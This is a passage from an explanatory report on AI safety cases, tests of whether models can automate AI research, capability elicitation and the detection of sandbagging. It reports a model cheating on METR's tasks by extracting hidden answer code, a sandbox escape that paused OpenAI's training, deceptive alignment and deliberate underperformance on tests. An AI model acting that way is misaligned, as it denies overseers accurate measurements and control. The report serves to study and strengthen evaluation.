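The five claims are unlikely to be independent. A model that deliberately hid its abilities would probably hide its goals too, making the claims about both false. The probability that all five claims are true could be anywhere from 75% to 95%, and it is higher the more their errors overlap. But more overlap also means that when the case fails, several protections tend to fail at once.

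A more detailed safety case can also look weaker than a vague one. If a case depends on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%, but splitting a claim in two does not make the model more dangerous. Reviewers should be suspicious of a high overall figure that depends on a few broad claims, because each broad claim may include several doubtful ones.

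A developer can make a stronger case with separate arguments that would each be enough alone. If two independent arguments each had a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one was sound would be 99%. OpenAI wrote in November that it uses several layers of protection so that it depends less on any one of them. A second layer adds much less if the same failure would defeat both, for example if a single deception could get past both the tests and the monitoring.

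### Why the argument from inability fails first

Only one of the five sub-claims is still about inability, namely that the model cannot carry on research without people. For a weaker model, almost the entire case could have rested on inability. Buhl and colleagues predicted in 2024 that developers would rely on this kind of argument at first but become less able to use it as their models crossed one dangerous threshold after another.

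A safety case can fail before the model reaches a dangerous level of ability. The case has to hold when the model is used with tools developed after its release, and after any further training that the case allows. If better tools and prompts are likely to add a year's worth of improvement, the case already fails for a model that is nine months short of the threshold. Measurement errors also matter more as a model approaches the threshold. A test that could be wrong by a factor of two is good enough for a model with a tenth of the dangerous level of ability, but not for one with three-quarters of it. More capable models are also better able to sandbag, so a low score is weaker evidence that they lack the ability.

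Inability is also harder to claim for AI research. A developer can try to keep knowledge of bioweapons out of its model and lose few customers, but it wants the model to be skilled at AI research, both to sell that skill and to use it. GPT-6.2 Astra is already High in self-improvement, so OpenAI could claim inability only for the Critical level.

The case then has to rest on the model's behaviour and its safeguards. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence by itself, because a model may behave well just to pass. Buhl and colleagues therefore expected developers to need evidence from inside the model or from its training, and a better understanding of how the model works than anyone had in 2024. They also expected more to depend on these arguments by the time developers needed them, because the models would be more dangerous.

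Until such evidence exists, a developer can reduce what it has to prove by narrowing the scope of the release. A safety case for letting fifty known companies use the model to review code needs much weaker claims about misuse than a case for giving access to anyone who will pay. Narrowing the release does less to reduce the risk from using the model in the developer's own research, where it would have the same access as before.

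### An objection from safety engineering

Safety cases for AI have drawn criticism from the field that invented them. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety and law at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method. They say the AI literature mostly imagines a developer that finishes a model, tests it, finds nothing alarming and concludes that it is safe to deploy. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and maintain it until the system goes out of service. Aircraft makers test how their planes cope with bird strikes, for example, but a plane is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development.

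Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", Charles Haddon-Cave's term for safety cases that have become a bureaucratic exercise in confirming what everyone has already decided. He used it in his 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan. They also find technical faults, such as a published template that offers evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Finally, they argue that Clymer and Buhl both recommend safety cases by pointing to their use in safety-critical industries, and that this recommendation loses its basis if AI researchers do not use those industries' methods.

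Their alternative is an example in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Two hazardous events sit beneath that goal: the model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while hiding different goals. For each event, the developer gives evidence of what it did during development, at deployment and afterwards.

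For weapons, Feakins and colleagues describe how to reduce the risk step by step. The dangerous knowledge comes from the training data, which is too vast for anyone to filter completely, so the developer trains the model on human ratings of its answers. Because this is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. A designated "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including the risk that training on human ratings can make a model more inclined to flatter its users.

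Unlike a test score, this gives a reviewer a record of each measure, the gap it left and the person who accepted the remaining risk. The record does not establish that the remaining risk is small enough. The evidence in the example comes from published research, not from measurements of a particular model.

Feakins and colleagues suggest handling the remaining risk with the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company may stop reducing a risk once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. But as Buhl and colleagues describe its use elsewhere, the principle applies to a middle range of risk, below a limit that nobody may exceed. An AI developer would first have to show that it was under the limit, and nobody can yet confidently measure the risk of losing control over a model.

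Defenders can reply that the idea of a continuing case was there from the start. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues called the safety case a living document and advised developers to sketch the argument during design, use the sketch to choose safeguards, and update the case after release when, for instance, someone found a new way around a filter. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge the passage but consider it brief.

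A stronger reply is that AI developers understand their product less well than aircraft engineers understand theirs. An engineer can calculate how a wing will bend under a given load, so a sound design is good evidence of a sound wing, but no one can calculate how a change in the training data will affect a model's goals. Records of careful development are still worth having, but tests of the finished model have to count for more than they would for an aircraft. As for the logical objection, structured arguments are useful whatever their history, because they expose gaps in a developer's reasoning and let people who disagree find out exactly where.

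The critics were right about timing, because most of the intrusions that developers disclosed in the summer of 2026 happened during testing, when a case written for deployment would not yet have existed. The UK government's AI Security Institute has since come to a similar view. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

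Ryan Greenblatt, who works in AI safety, also doubts the approach. In a 2025 article cited by Feakins and colleagues, he says he thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and he would rather have developers concentrate on gathering evidence and publish risk reports. An employee who has to argue that a release is safe has a motive to overlook bad news. Asking for an estimate of the risk instead reduces that motive, because the employee can report a high number and still have done the job.

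One possible remedy, suggested by Clymer and colleagues, is to review the safety case alongside a risk case, a rival document arguing that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. Neither fact shows that a risk case would fail as a supplement to a safety case. A company whose revenue depends on the release especially needs someone to argue the other side.

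### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI moved towards safety cases for training, the stage its critics had said was missing. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards its successes. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings its own complexity.

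According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants developers to follow technical guidelines that include checking their training data, partly by hand, and penalising models that exploit flaws in the grading. Developers should track how often a model recognises a test, and decide how high that rate can go before it blocks further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks acceptable might learn to disguise what it is thinking. Developers should also attack their own sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models train, and keep tamper-proof records of what the models did.

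Other guidelines deal with who can stop a run. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several senior leaders, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and that each should have a veto. The executives in charge of the run should answer for the case and any incidents in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace everything a misaligned model contributed to, such as training data or grades for other models. If a model helps build its successors, this record would help the developer work out which later models a fault had reached.

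These guidelines can contribute to a safety case, but a developer that followed them all would still have to argue to reviewers that the remaining risk is acceptable. Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, thinks the list is a good one to aim for but doubts that it would be enough to make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would extend the veto to the board and technical staff. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, which would give reviewers much better evidence about the model's goals.

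The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express. A good case for a training run would not justify a release, because the setting changes. During training, the developer can argue that the model is in a sandbox with no live internet connection, but that argument no longer applies once the model works on customers' computers. Claims about how the developer trained the model carry over, but the rest of the case needs new support. OpenAI wrote in November that it relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. As access widens, the model's alignment and the controls on the whole system matter more.

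OpenAI resumed frontier reinforcement learning on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines. It had paused this training because of an escape from one of its sandboxes, and before resuming it added safeguards and barred frontier models in training from the internet. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that later that month the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system. Each vulnerability is a possible defeater for a safety case that depends on containment.

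A company's own staff are often in the best position to find such flaws. OpenAI's guidelines call for written dissents that imagine how a run might go wrong, but employees will write them only if they feel safe doing so. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired, told the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had left colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the safety-case programme, and Korbak and Balesni had helped to write early sketches of safety cases before they joined. The letter gives only their side of the dispute, but if they are right about this effect, a reviewer should give less weight to an absence of dissent in OpenAI's safety cases.

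## Tests of what the model can do in AI research

One claim in the worked safety case was that the model cannot carry on AI research without people. The most direct test would be to leave the model alone for months with a company's computers and see whether it produced a better model. That would be dangerous with a model that might succeed, so testers set smaller tasks that they think the model would have to manage first. If it fails them, the developer infers that it could not carry on the research alone either.

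*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual testing procedure. Testers list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for each, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, the developer holds back the release or stops training until it has dealt with the risk. If it can't, the developer treats the model as safe to deploy. Barnett and Thiergart argue that concluding a model is safe because it failed the tasks depends on assumptions that developers rarely state.

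### What a failed test has to assume

Testers need to have thought of every serious threat. For misuse, they need to anticipate how attackers would use the model to cause harm, which is difficult if the attacker is a state, but conceivable. A model acting on its own might notice ways to cause harm that no person has considered. In AI research, testers might check whether a model can build its successor alone, and overlook one that can't but could still tamper with the successor's training data.

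The proxy tasks must also be necessary steps towards the harm. For example, if most AI progress came from thousands of small engineering gains that nobody publishes, a model that can't write a publishable paper might still speed up progress a lot.

Finally, the testers need to have drawn out the model's full ability (see the next section). Barnett and Thiergart thought this was easier to show when the risk is misuse, because a developer can give its testers more than any customer will get, such as a version without safety training. To rule out harm by the model itself, testers have to get close to the limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart saw no way to show that testers had done so.

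Developers also use tests to predict whether the next model will be dangerous. They look for precursors, which are weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. This assumes that the precursors do appear first, and early enough for someone to notice them and stop development. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can rigorously justify either assumption.

They want regulators to make developers publish and defend such assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the defence, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate. They also think the assumptions about autonomous models can't currently be justified, so the proposal would amount to a ban on near-human-level models for now. A reviewer who rejects the proposal can still use the list by looking for defeaters to each assumption.

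### Measuring ability in hours of human work

Early test suites for AI research each had their own scoring scale. MLE-bench tested agents on 75 data-science competitions, RE-Bench on seven research-engineering problems, and PaperBench on replicating published papers. It was hard to tell from any of these scores how much of a researcher's job a model could do.

METR expresses a model's test results as a 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on RE-Bench, a set of software tasks called HCAST, and 66 shorter tasks.

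To find it, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

odds of success = (*h*/*t*)^*k*,

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *k* is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model with an eight-hour horizon and, for simplicity, *k* = 1. Its odds are even on an eight-hour task, four to one in favour (80%) on a two-hour task, and four to one against (20%) on a 32-hour task. It would still complete about one in six tasks that take a person a 40-hour week. An eight-hour horizon therefore isn't a limit of eight hours, particularly for a developer that can run many copies and keep the best result.

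The human times are also uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an enlarged version of the test, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. METR also found that the trend over time depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set.

A tenfold increase in time horizon does not always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. He found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Part of the early growth in time horizons may have come from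 models passing through this range, where difficulty barely rises, which is a reason for caution in extrapolating the trend.

### When the test stopped giving an answer

In November 2025 a time horizon could still support a finding of low risk. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so even the top of the range was less than a working day. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessors in its ability to automate AI research. This conclusion also relied on the model's architecture and training incentives not having changed in any important way.

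Seven months later the same method gave three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, depending on how METR (2026) scored attempts that involved cheating. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

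| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

When a model steals the answer to a problem, the attempt doesn't show whether it could have solved the problem itself, so scoring the theft as a failure can make the model look weaker than it is. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval for Sol's horizon runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. By the standard method, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. If the cheating counted as success, Sol's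 horizon was nearly seven working weeks.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark results, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This judgement about Sol was probably sound. But an argument from the trend assumes that the new model is not a sudden jump in capabilities, which is one of the main things a pre-release test should detect.

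### Testing models on real research work

Developers can avoid some of the problems with proxies by measuring models on their own researchers' work. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. From August to October, they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

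The tasks that researchers delegate to AI agents are part of the research itself, so nobody has to argue that they resemble it. But researchers choose what to delegate, and if they hand over harder work as the agents improve, the success rate could stay flat while ability rises. Outsiders also can't rerun the tasks.

A 35% success rate may also be more useful than it seems, because a model can attempt a task several times. If five attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%. In practice, a model that fails once is likely to fail again for the same reason. Someone also has to recognise the good attempt, which is easy when the goal is to make a program run faster but much harder when judging whether an experiment was worth doing.

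In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam uses the company data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Naam estimates that the tasks agents can complete with an 80% success rate are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes long at Google. Estimates derived from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR bases task lengths on how long a generally skilled programmer would take, while a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Naam attributes much of the rest to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks leave out because their tasks need clear right answers.

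His comparison is a good reason to doubt that a model with a 40-hour time horizon can do a week of a researcher's work, but it is weaker evidence that a model is safe. Researchers at OpenAI and Google were trying to get their work done rather than test the agents' limits, so their success rates don't show the most that the agents could do. An 80% threshold is also far stricter than a developer needs when it can check results easily and try again.

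Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found a similar gap when it tested six models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, even though the two in the title lead Epoch's index of general capability.

Another kind of test measures how much a model can speed up working code. Anthropic has used such a task with training code. METR tested people working with models in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 to speed up a script for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Running time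 can keep falling after strong models would all have reached a fixed pass mark, so this kind of task can distinguish between them for longer. However, it tests only whether a model can improve code towards a goal that someone else has set.

### Agents on unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent has to decide for itself how to answer a question. They used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the findings. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables is given data that no longer resembles the data it was built for.

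For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs for experiments, and open access to the web. One of the original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The research team patched one bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer rewrites. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

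The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started from hypotheses much like those in the original papers but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting the change in data, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such method would work. Its reviewer called that conclusion a huge leap.

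The agents also had plenty of warning. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, and in fifteen rounds their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats rather than changing the research. Each finished with more than half of its budget for model use unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

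Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They also note that the original authors had spent months on their questions, so a good researcher given six days might have been rejected too. But the reviewers criticized basic reasoning, and the agents had time and money left, so a lack of resources doesn't explain much of the failure.

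The authors also say they do not know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. Much of it may consist of improving a well-defined measure, and they list experiments in which agents have already beaten human experts at that, such as training small language models. A model can also greatly speed up research that it can't do alone. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI, while people remained in control. So the two rejections are evidence against full automation in mid-2026, but they don't show that such models have little effect on the pace of AI research.

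### Why success tells more than failure

If an agent had produced even one paper that the original authors accepted, that would have shown it could do this kind of research at least sometimes, provided it hadn't cheated or found the answer online. But a failure may come from a bug, a poor prompt, a short deadline or deliberate underperformance rather than a lack of ability.

The small number of questions makes this worse. A model that could answer three such questions in four would still fail two in a row about 6% of the time. To be 95% confident that a model succeeds less than about 6% of the time, testers would need to see it fail 50 out of 50 independent questions. At the budget Kirgis and colleagues used, that would require $150,000 of model use and 50 research teams willing to hand over unpublished work and grade the results.

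A long run of failures on well-chosen tasks is still useful evidence, but a test can't provide it once the test saturates, meaning that the best models solve nearly all of its tasks. A model that can do a day's work and one that can do a year's will then both score close to 100%, so the developer can't tell from the score which it has. Most of the tasks METR originally used to measure time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so the test was bound to saturate at about the level of ability where developers most needed its results.

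Once a model saturates a test, the developer can no longer use the result as evidence that the model can't run a research programme. Saturation doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because a model that passes every one-day task may still be unable to run such a programme. Anthropic was close to losing this evidence with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and put more weight on a survey of its own staff.

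### What a harder test would need

The obvious remedy is to use longer tasks, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two specialists do every task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks. Testers could save money by estimating how long the tasks take humans, as METR did for most of its long tasks, but errors in those estimates would make the horizon inaccurate.

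The tasks might not stay useful for long either. In METR's original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 11.3 hours, the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, to 32 hours in about six months. New models would then be solving half of the new tasks, perhaps before the testers had finished timing people on them.

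Measuring task length alone would also leave out judgement. Developers can train models by reinforcement learning wherever a computer can check the answer, so models improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to turn into tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the faster progress might not extend to work that is harder to check. Models can also cheat an automatic scorer, as Sol did.

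METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, Newsroom America reports. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing a good test is part of AI research, so the first result is fairly direct evidence that the models still lacked an ability a research organisation needs.

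Human graders make errors too. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues note that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Using graders who know the question well should help. Testers could also have skilled people attempt the same questions in the same six days, and mix their papers with the agents' without telling the graders who wrote each one. That would reduce the bias against AI-written work and show how often a competent researcher fails the test. Nobody knows that failure rate for the questions Kirgis and colleagues used.

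## Elicitation: showing that the tests drew out the model's full ability

To rely on a model's failure in a test, a developer has to show that the model would also have failed with better prompts and tools. This takes elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, further training and computing power to get the model to show its full ability in the test.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024), a model exhibits an ability if it does the task well when prompted, and possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A prompt that includes a French dictionary is not a reasonable test of whether a model can translate French, because the prompt supplies the ability. Testers can try only some of the possible prompts, so a model's best score is a lower bound on its ability, unless it cheated or had memorised the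 answers.

This definition leaves out abilities that appear only after further training. Someone who has the weights, or a customer whom the developer allows to fine-tune the model, can bring out these abilities. How hard the developer has to test therefore depends on what people with access could do to the model.

### What raises a score

Testers usually start by asking for a version of the model without refusal training, because a model that declines to write hacking code may still be able to write it. But removing refusals can damage the model, so testers need to try both versions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, mentions two tests in which an OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards than without them.

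Further training can matter more than any other part of elicitation. METR (2024) measured its effect on 195 fairly easy agent tasks, such as repairing a server or building a simple website. With the same simple agent software, GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and 30% afterward. That gain was about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but it may be somewhat inflated because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the earlier version.

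METR then tried to raise the score with new prompts, tools for browsing and editing files, and a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. The score rose to 38%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Two well-known open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent with the same model. Testers can easily lower a model's score by accident, and they may struggle to raise it much further once a competent developer has trained the model to act as an agent.

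More computing power at run time and repeated attempts also raise scores. METR allowed 500,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task, at least ten times what an efficient solution would need, and scores had levelled off by that limit. This is evidence that more computing would not have helped that agent. If scores are still rising at the limit, they partly reflect how much computing the testers allowed. For dangerous abilities, the best of several attempts can matter more than the average, since an attacker needs only one good set of instructions for a weapon.

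Finally, testers can have experts spend more time reading what the model did. A specialist may notice that an agent nearly solved a problem but submitted its answer without checking it, a mistake that a short instruction could fix.

### Which failures testers should fix

If testers fixed every mistake a model made, they would end up doing the task themselves. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) propose a way to decide which mistakes to fix. Testers practise on one set of tasks and keep a second set for the final test. On the practice set, they improve the prompts, tools and training until they have dealt with the main causes of failure. Then they run the final test and read the failed attempts.

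METR calls a failure spurious if it is unrelated to the model's ability and has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions and a refusal on ethical grounds. Testers fix these and run the task again, or count the attempt as a success. If a model passed 40 of 100 tasks and 15 of its failures were spurious, the testers could report a score of 55%. A failure is real if it has no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. Testers try to fix real failures on the practice set, but count them as failures in the final test. Some failures fall in between. For example, an agent may check its work so carefully that it runs out of budget, and telling it to hurry would help on that task but hurt on others. Testers can correct these failures in the final test, or try to fix them beforehand and count any that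 remain.

METR also lists warning signs. A model that fails many easy tasks probably needs more elicitation. If the score drops after testers exclude or repeat some attempts, the testers may be manipulating the result. At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that their safety margin is sufficient. Ideally, another team later tries to beat the score. METR had not yet used this method for a full evaluation, and described its recommendations as "informed and reasoned guesses only".

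### What the EU and the developers require

Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show how they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" and minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging, according to a clause quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The clause lists computing power at run time, rate limits, agent software, tools, fine-tuning and prompts as means of elicitation. The standard rises as methods improve, but even the best available method may miss a lot of a model's ability, and the clause sets no numerical limit on how much.

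Seven of the twelve company policies that METR compared include a commitment on elicitation. OpenAI says it tests with the highest settings, the best agent software available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It says it should also fine-tune the model if it plans to release the weights. Microsoft says its elicitation effort should match the resources of the people who might misuse the model. Anthropic's policy at the time, since replaced, required the company to show that researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker could not get sufficiently useful results.

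These commitments mostly compare the testers' elicitation with what an attacker could get from the model. For AI research, a better comparison is with what the developer's own researchers can get from it, since they have the best tools and the most computing power and work with the model every day. A test that gives the model weaker tools than those researchers use will underestimate what it can do inside the company.

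### What a release report should disclose

Outsiders can judge a company's elicitation only if the company describes it. The STREAM reporting standard sets a minimum and a full-credit level for each item in a report. For elicitation, the minimum is a list of the methods used for each test. Full credit also requires details of the prompts, any fine-tuning data, and the limits on time and tokens. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the company can instead show it to an independent body that vouches for it. The standard covers only question-and-answer tests and similar benchmarks in chemistry and biology, but McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to AI self-improvement would be relatively straightforward.

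In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predated the standard and were among the most detailed of their time. None gave full details of elicitation or specified what result would have disproved its conclusions.

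The version of a test can hide an improvement between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Both models may have been close to the ceiling on the easier version.

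Together, STREAM, METR's guidelines and the Code's clause on sandbagging suggest that a release report should disclose:

- which version of the model the developer tested, and how its abilities differ from those of the version on release
- which safeguards were active, how often the model refused, and how hard the testers tried to get round the refusals
- the prompts, tools and agent software, and the data for any further training
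- the limits on attempts, time and tokens, and whether scores were still rising when the model reached them
- who did the elicitation and how many hours they spent
- why the model failed the tasks it failed, and which failures the testers fixed or counted as successes
- average and best scores, with their margins of error and the results under other test conditions
- how the testers looked for sandbagging, and whether their method works on models known to sandbag
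- the allowance for later improvements, the reasons for it, and the date when it runs out
- what result would have changed the conclusion, how long reviewers had to consider the results before release, and whether any of them disagreed.

A developer could disclose all of this and still have run a bad test, but the disclosure would let outsiders notice that the test was bad. They can't do that when a report gives only a score and mentions "custom" training.

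### How wide the safety margin has to be

Suppose a developer tests its model on a set of long research tasks. All the numbers in this example are invented. The developer has decided that a model able to complete 60% of the tasks might carry on AI research without people. Its model completes 36%. Because the set is small, the true figure could be 6 points higher. The developer plans to test again in six months, and expects better prompts and tools to add at most 10 points by then. The highest plausible score before the next test is

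36 + 6 + 10 = 52%.

This is 8 points below the threshold, so the margin is enough. It would not be enough in two similar cases:

| Invented case | Score | Test error | Allowance for improvements | Total | Below 60%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers use the model as it is | 36% | 6 | 10 | 52% | Yes |
| Customers can also fine-tune the model | 36% | 6 | 20 | 62% | No |
| A newer model, which customers use as it is | 48% | 6 | 10 | 64% | No |

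The same score can justify one form of release but not another. The newer model fails even though its score is 12 points below the threshold.

The allowance is the hardest number to defend. A developer might start from the 8 points that METR gained on GPT-4. Each of METR's two scores had a margin of error of 6 points, so if the errors were independent, the true gain could have been from about zero to 16 points. An allowance of 16 would bring the total in the first case to 58%, leaving a margin of 2 points. METR also said its gain might be too low as a guide, because its tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, for which OpenAI may have left more room for easy improvement, and because it did not have full access to the model for fine-tuning.

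Another approach, used in *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, measures an improvement by how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same gain. If a new tool helps as much as training with five times the computing power, and the developer expects a model to need twenty times to reach the threshold, the tool alone will not get it there. This puts different kinds of improvement on one scale, but the forecast is explicitly preliminary and involves a lot of guesswork. Anthropic's earlier policy called for a new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements, because the company had no way to measure their effect more precisely.

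Any margin also depends on who will be working on the model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a method in which testers stand in for the people who might misuse a model and try to misuse it at least as well as those people would. This can work for a known group of users over a few months, but not for an open-weight release, because no team can stand in for every machine-learning researcher in the world for years to come. Redwood Research suggests forecasting improvements and rerunning the tests as conditions change, but once the weights are public, new tests can only be used to warn people about a danger.

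### Looking for deliberate underperformance

An allowance for better tools assumes the model was trying during the tests. If it was sandbagging, the gap between its score and its ability could be any size, so no margin based on ordinary improvements would reliably cover it. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is also harder to detect than other misbehaviour, because testers have to compare the model's performance with an ability they may not know.

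Researchers study this problem by building models whose hidden ability they know. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do well only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without it. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Poor demonstrations recovered less, however many there were. When the researchers lacked good demonstrations but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning still often worked.

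Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether they could recover an ability they knew was there. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic set the harder task of identifying which models were hiding an ability. One team prepared five models, two that underperformed on certain tests and three that were honest. A second team had to tell them apart.

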